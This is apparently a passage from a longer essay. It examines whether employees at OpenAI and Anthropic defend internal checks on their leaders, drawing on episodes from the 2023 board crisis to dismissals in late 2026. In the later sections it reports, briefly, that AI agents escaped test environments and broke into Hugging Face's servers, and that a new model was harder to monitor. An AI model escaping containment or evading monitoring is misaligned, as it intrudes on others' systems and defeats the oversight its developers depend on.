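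The dispute at OpenAI involved the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, the same check that Calder's leaders weaken in step 5. Nobody had eroded that power at OpenAI before the directors used it to dismiss Altman in one evening. Staff overturned the dismissal within five days. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

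The rules stayed the same, but the board's power to dismiss Altman was weaker afterwards. Directors who consider dismissing him again must take into account that they could lose most of the staff, so they will see L, the harm to the project, as much larger than their predecessors did.

### Why almost everyone signed

OpenAI employees had a good deal of money at stake. The company was arranging for them to sell stock at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times that spring's, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The order in which people acted helps separate this motive from the others.

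| When | What employees did | What they could rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday night | Three senior researchers resigned | No job offer from Microsoft and no mass protest |
| Monday morning | About 500 had signed the letter | A promise of jobs at Microsoft for everyone |
| Monday evening | More than 200 others had signed | The same promise, and the knowledge that most colleagues had signed |

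The three who resigned on Friday, including the research director Jakub Pachocki, did so before anyone had made resigning safe. Loyalty to Altman or anger at the directors probably explains their choice better than money does, though researchers of their rank could expect to find work quickly.

Microsoft's offer made the threat in the letter believable. Shortly before the letter appeared, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there, and the signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions too. But leaving would have destroyed much of the value of their OpenAI stock, and Business Insider reported a few weeks later that hardly anyone had wanted to go.

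According to the same report, long-serving employees with the most equity drafted the letter, then phoned colleagues late Sunday night to ask for signatures. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, told *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that many staff thought the company would collapse without Altman and that some feared retaliation. Toner has an obvious interest in this account. Still, pressure of this kind would explain the last few hundred signatures better than the share sale does.

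Suppose Altman's return was worth $1 million to an engineer, but once most of her colleagues had signed, her signature raised the chance of it by only 0.1 percentage points. Her expected gain from signing was then $1,000. If she also saw a 1% chance that not signing would later lose her $500,000 in pay and promotion, signing saved her an expected $5,000. These figures are hypothetical, but the incentive to sign is clear enough. An objector usually bears the cost c, but here the people who didn't sign were the ones at risk. Fewer than the 747 people who signed would therefore have fought for Altman alone.

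Because the directors stayed silent, staff heard only one side of the dispute. The signatories complained that they had repeatedly asked for specific facts and had never received written evidence. Such evidence did exist, since Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors, who did not show it to staff. The signatories also wrote that the directors had told the company's leadership team that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit board that puts humanity ahead of the business might reasonably believe that, but it sounded like proof that the directors were unfit to people who thought the company and its mission were the same thing.

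These explanations mostly complement one another. The share sale and loyalty gave people reasons to want Altman back, and Microsoft gave them somewhere else to work. The directors' silence left hardly anyone inside able to argue for the board, which made it easy for a majority to become nearly unanimous. Of these factors, the silence could most plausibly have been different, because it was the only one the directors controlled. But they had a reason for it. Toner said they expected Altman to do everything possible to undermine them if he learned of the plan.

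Leaders can weaken a board in small steps, none of which gives opponents an event to rally against. If the board can only dismiss the leader or do nothing, then acting at all gives the leader's supporters such an event. OpenAI's directors might have met less resistance if they had begun with a smaller step, such as requiring their own approval for the next release and publishing the reason.

### Objecting alone in 2024

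By then, OpenAI had for years been privately restricting another check, the freedom of staff to criticise the company. It asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed. Each departing employee faced the choice alone and could not easily learn what others had done.

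That ended within about a week once Vox published the terms in May 2024. Altman said he had not known about the provision on equity, and OpenAI dropped it and released most former employees from their promises. The people who had signed the terms already knew them, but now everyone knew at the same time and knew that everyone else did, as the theory of joint objection would predict. The company also suddenly faced outside embarrassment, which may have mattered more.

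Many safety researchers left instead of staying to object. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of very capable AI, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, told Fortune that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He did not think the departures were coordinated and described people individually giving up. When half a group leaves this way, those who remain lose many of the colleagues they were waiting to follow.

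In June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism of the company, to set up an anonymous route for reporting risks to the board and outside bodies, and to tolerate public warnings if that route failed. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of the seven who had left gave their names, while all four who still worked there stayed anonymous. One current Google DeepMind researcher signed by name, though. The numbers are tiny, but they are what one would expect if employees feared for their jobs more than they doubted the letter's demands.

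One recent reason for that fear was OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the company had earlier given him a warning for sending directors a memo about weak protection against theft, and that a company lawyer had asked about his loyalty and what he was doing during the board crisis. OpenAI accused him of leaking information, which he disputed, and said that his security concerns had not led to the dismissal.

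### Who objected to OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI reached its present structure in several steps over ten months. It originally planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and to end the nonprofit's control of the business.

| Date | What happened | Who objected publicly | Their position at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
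| December 2024 | The board announced the plan to end nonprofit control | Twelve people who asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and the signatories of a letter from Not For Private Gain (both in April 2025) | The twelve were former employees, as were the letter's signatories from OpenAI |
| May 2025 | The board said the nonprofit would keep control after all | Not For Private Gain, which wanted firmer guarantees | Its organiser, Page Hedley, was a former employee |
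| October 2025 | Nonprofit critics of the plan revealed that OpenAI's lawyers had sent them subpoenas | Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment | Current employee |
| 28 October 2025 | The new structure took effect | Not For Private Gain and other outside groups | Former employees and outsiders |

Achiam objected to how the company was treating its critics, not to the restructuring. He began his comment with "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", and few insiders have described the career risk of objecting so directly.

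Several things could explain why nearly all the people who objected by name to the structure itself had left OpenAI. Current employees had more to lose, those who disagreed most may already have gone, and many who remained may have approved, since the new company could raise money more easily and its stock was simpler to value. The public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but it suggests that staff were not the main obstacle to the original plan. OpenAI said it decided to keep nonprofit control after discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have gone to court to block the change. Former employees helped by telling those officials what the nonprofit's control had meant to the people it recruited.

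Dividing the change into stages helped its opponents in this case. The board's announcement of its plan in December 2024 caused them no irreversible loss, and they had four months to organise before the directors revised it. Opponents don't get that time when a company weakens a check by changing a rule overnight.

### Staff letters and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on military use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government moved to cut the company off from federal work. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to hold to the same limits.

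OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of that month, then amended it within days after criticism from staff and the public. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over the agreement. She objected partly because the company had announced the deal before defining the safeguards.

At Anthropic, staff and leaders were initially on the same side. Curi reports that the company's researchers later complicated its attempt to negotiate a settlement. The disputed limits governed what a customer could do with the models and did not let anyone inside Anthropic stop or reverse its leaders' decisions. The episode is therefore evidence that staff will defend a principle in public, but only indirect evidence about whether they would defend a safety committee.

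Anthropic's staff could also tell exactly what would count as surrender, because two limits were in writing, the government had named them, and newspapers covered the dispute daily. Insiders rarely have anything so definite to cite when a reporting line moves from the board to the chief executive.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers who worked on safeguards leaving OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other in February. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that it had been hard to let values govern actions there, but he named no particular check. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over a product decision, the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT.

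### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signers included 394 OpenAI employees, according to the October 2026 open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote that letter just after OpenAI dismissed them. Wang had coined the term "pacing".

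That is more than a third of the signatures. But OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025, so unless it has shrunk, no more than about a tenth of its staff signed, compared with the 97% who signed the November 2023 letter.

The comparison is informative but not entirely fair, because people can worry about the pace of AI without trusting a government to control it. Staff who signed the 2023 letter stood to regain a popular leader and rescue a share sale, and nearly everyone they knew was signing. Staff who signed the 2026 petition were asking for a slower industry, which might reduce the value of their own stock. The petition attracted far fewer names, as we would expect if money and peer pressure matter as much as earlier sections suggest.

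However, signing does not seem to have been very risky. The petitioners asked a government to constrain all developers together, which leaders could endorse without giving up any power to their own staff or directors. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called publicly for slower development in September, so an employee who signed in July was not far from her leaders' position. The petition also avoided the usual objection that rivals would go ahead if one company slowed down.

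### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the main training stage of new models, resigned from Anthropic and announced that he was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, because both were racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

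Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before its employees start to earn their stock. He still held stock in OpenAI. If his Anthropic grant was to vest evenly over four years, staying two more months would have secured an eighth of it, and he would still have forfeited the rest by leaving then. Anthropic was already preparing to go public when he left. Coxon pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation of the company, which answered critics who dismiss such warnings as marketing.

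Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed the warning under their own names. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, who put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable systems, said more senior employees tended to be more worried.

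Hubinger's and Marks's endorsements matter more for the theory than the resignation does, because colleagues could see that both had spoken out and kept their jobs. But both are unusually hard to replace, so a new recruit would be unwise to assume she has the same protection.

Reactions inside the company suggest that few employees hid their doubts from one another. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on messages in an internal group chat. One employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what everybody had been saying, and another welcomed the move from the chat into public. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described colleagues organising through internal channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some had urged their executives to pause development.

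If those messages are representative, people at Anthropic knew that their colleagues were worried about the general danger of AI, so pluralistic ignorance on that point was not the main obstacle to joint objection. They could still have misjudged how many would act. The messages may also overstate the earlier agreement, because it is easy to write that everyone agreed all along once somebody else has taken the risk.

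Coxon attributed the silence to fear of rivals. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that researchers see the hazards but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Coxon told Mills that this fear sometimes went too far, describing "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. This is one insider's impression, but it is consistent with laboratory staff misjudging their rivals as voters misjudge the other party.

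Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners or skip steps in the oversight process. He objected to gradual erosion before it had begun, based on where he expected it to lead. Hubinger held much the same view of the danger but decided to stay, so they disagreed more about what one person could achieve inside the company (q) than about how bad things were.

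Four days after Coxon resigned, Altman and Amodei both called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI planned to delay its stock market listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The resignation probably made an existing problem harder to ignore. VandeHei and Allen note that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had voiced similar alarm a few days before it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed during the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

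On the same day, Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. This promise came closer to a new check on a company's leaders than anything else that followed that summer's protests.

### Brockman's donations and OpenAI's lobbying

Staff also had some influence over their leaders' politics. In September 2026, Brockman cancelled a further $25 million for a pro-AI political group after open criticism by researchers. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed an Illinois bill on transparency and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

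OpenAI's spokesperson said there was a lot of debate inside the company, but attributed its policy positions to what it saw in its own technology. Executives also had good reason to help write regulation once they regarded some of it as inevitable. Staff pressure and these other causes all pushed the company toward the same positions, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The critics seem to have faced few consequences for speaking up. Largely permissive rules let them dispute company strategy on social media, and an investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives had to put safety first and accept regulation if they wanted to keep their best researchers. In the inequality, these researchers had a high q and a low c. The investor's remark also suggests that this could change quickly if AI took over more of the research.

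Neither Brockman's donations nor OpenAI's position on state bills was a check. An audit law could become one, because auditors would answer to someone other than the chief executive. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. Whether or not that is fair, staff influence is not automatically a safeguard, because researchers are unelected and could use the same leverage to obstruct a rule that the public wanted.

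### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang managed safety programmes.

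OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, but did not describe particular violations or connect them with METR. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

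The researchers tell it differently. Each gave a separate account.

| Researcher | What OpenAI's complaint was, as the researcher understood it | The researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, as OpenAI told him orally | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |
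| Balesni | Apparently his work with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and kept his managers informed |

Balesni also wrote that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. All three denied being the source of a September press report about the company's new model, which was harder to monitor.

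Both sides could be partly right. A company investigating a serious security breach has to control what people share, and it may have evidence it cannot publish without harming the people concerned or its position in a lawsuit. But Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies on the investigation while they worked on it. If so, someone could have followed the working norms in August and still have broken the rules as the company interpreted them in October.

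Objecting became riskier for the colleagues who remained because they didn't know exactly what the three had done wrong. An engineer who doesn't know what to avoid may avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak and colleagues made this their main complaint, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. They also asked it to honour Altman's promise of access for independent evaluators, because they feared the company might use their dismissal to narrow that access.

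They sent the letter to three bodies responsible for overseeing safety, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, and published it on 8 October. OpenAI publicly defended its decision the next day. Forlini describes continuing argument among OpenAI's staff, but nothing close to the revolt of 2023.

Staff do not always turn against leaders who withhold their reasons. In 2023, 97% of employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign after they dismissed a founder without giving details, but most employees did nothing publicly when management dismissed three researchers without giving details in 2026. The managers of 2026 controlled everyone's work and pay, whereas three of the four directors in 2023 were part-time outsiders and the fourth, Sutskever, soon signed the letter himself. Most employees also cared less about three researchers than about a founder and a pending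 share sale. Many may also have believed the company, and they had reason to if they had seen leaks cause real damage.

Korbak and colleagues closed their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Hundreds of employees had posted the same words in November 2023 to get Altman back.

### Protests without a check, and steps without a protest

Only some of these episodes test whether insiders defend checks on their leaders.

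| Episode | What was in dispute | A check on leaders? | One step or many? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter of November 2023 | The board's dismissal of Altman | Yes, but staff opposed its use | One |
| Exit agreements, to 2024 | Freedom to criticise the company | Yes | Many private ones |
| Restructuring, 2024 to 2025 | The nonprofit's control | Yes | Several |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Military uses of AI models | No, a limit on a customer | Several demands and deals |
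| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government action on the pace of AI | No | No particular step |
| Coxon and his supporters, 2026 | The race between companies | No particular one | No particular step |
| Brockman's donations, 2026 | Political spending | No | One planned donation |
| Dismissals of October 2026 | Contact with outside evaluators and open debate | Partly | One, so far |

Serving employees protested openly and in large numbers three times: for Altman's return, over the Pentagon's demands and for a slower industry. None of these protests was in defence of a check on their own leaders. Most of the people who publicly defended such a check under their own names had already left or lost their jobs, with a few exceptions such as the Google DeepMind researcher who signed the letter of June 2024.

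That pattern is what we would expect if staff stood to lose something by objecting, but eight episodes cannot establish it, particularly as five of them centre on OpenAI or its executives. Reporters cover OpenAI more than its competitors, and its staff post more freely. A lack of public objections at a company could mean that its employees are loyal, that they are afraid or that its rules are good.

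A bigger problem is that journalists report conflicts. Steps that nobody opposes produce no letter, resignation or leak, so they rarely enter the record. If a laboratory made forty small changes to its checks in three years and staff fought two of them, outsiders would read only about those two and conclude that its employees are vigilant. The minutes of the Israeli boards did not have this bias because they included every decision, contested or not. No AI developer has published anything similar.

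The exit agreements are a rare case in which an unopposed step became public, and that took years and one person's willingness to risk nearly $2 million. Other steps are described in published documents that few people read. In July 2026, the month of the petition, Anthropic narrowed its promise about which staff would see unredacted risk reports. The change resembles a much milder form of step 2 at Calder, and it drew no comparable petition. Anthropic's staff may not have noticed it, or they may have thought, perhaps correctly, that enough people would still read the reports.
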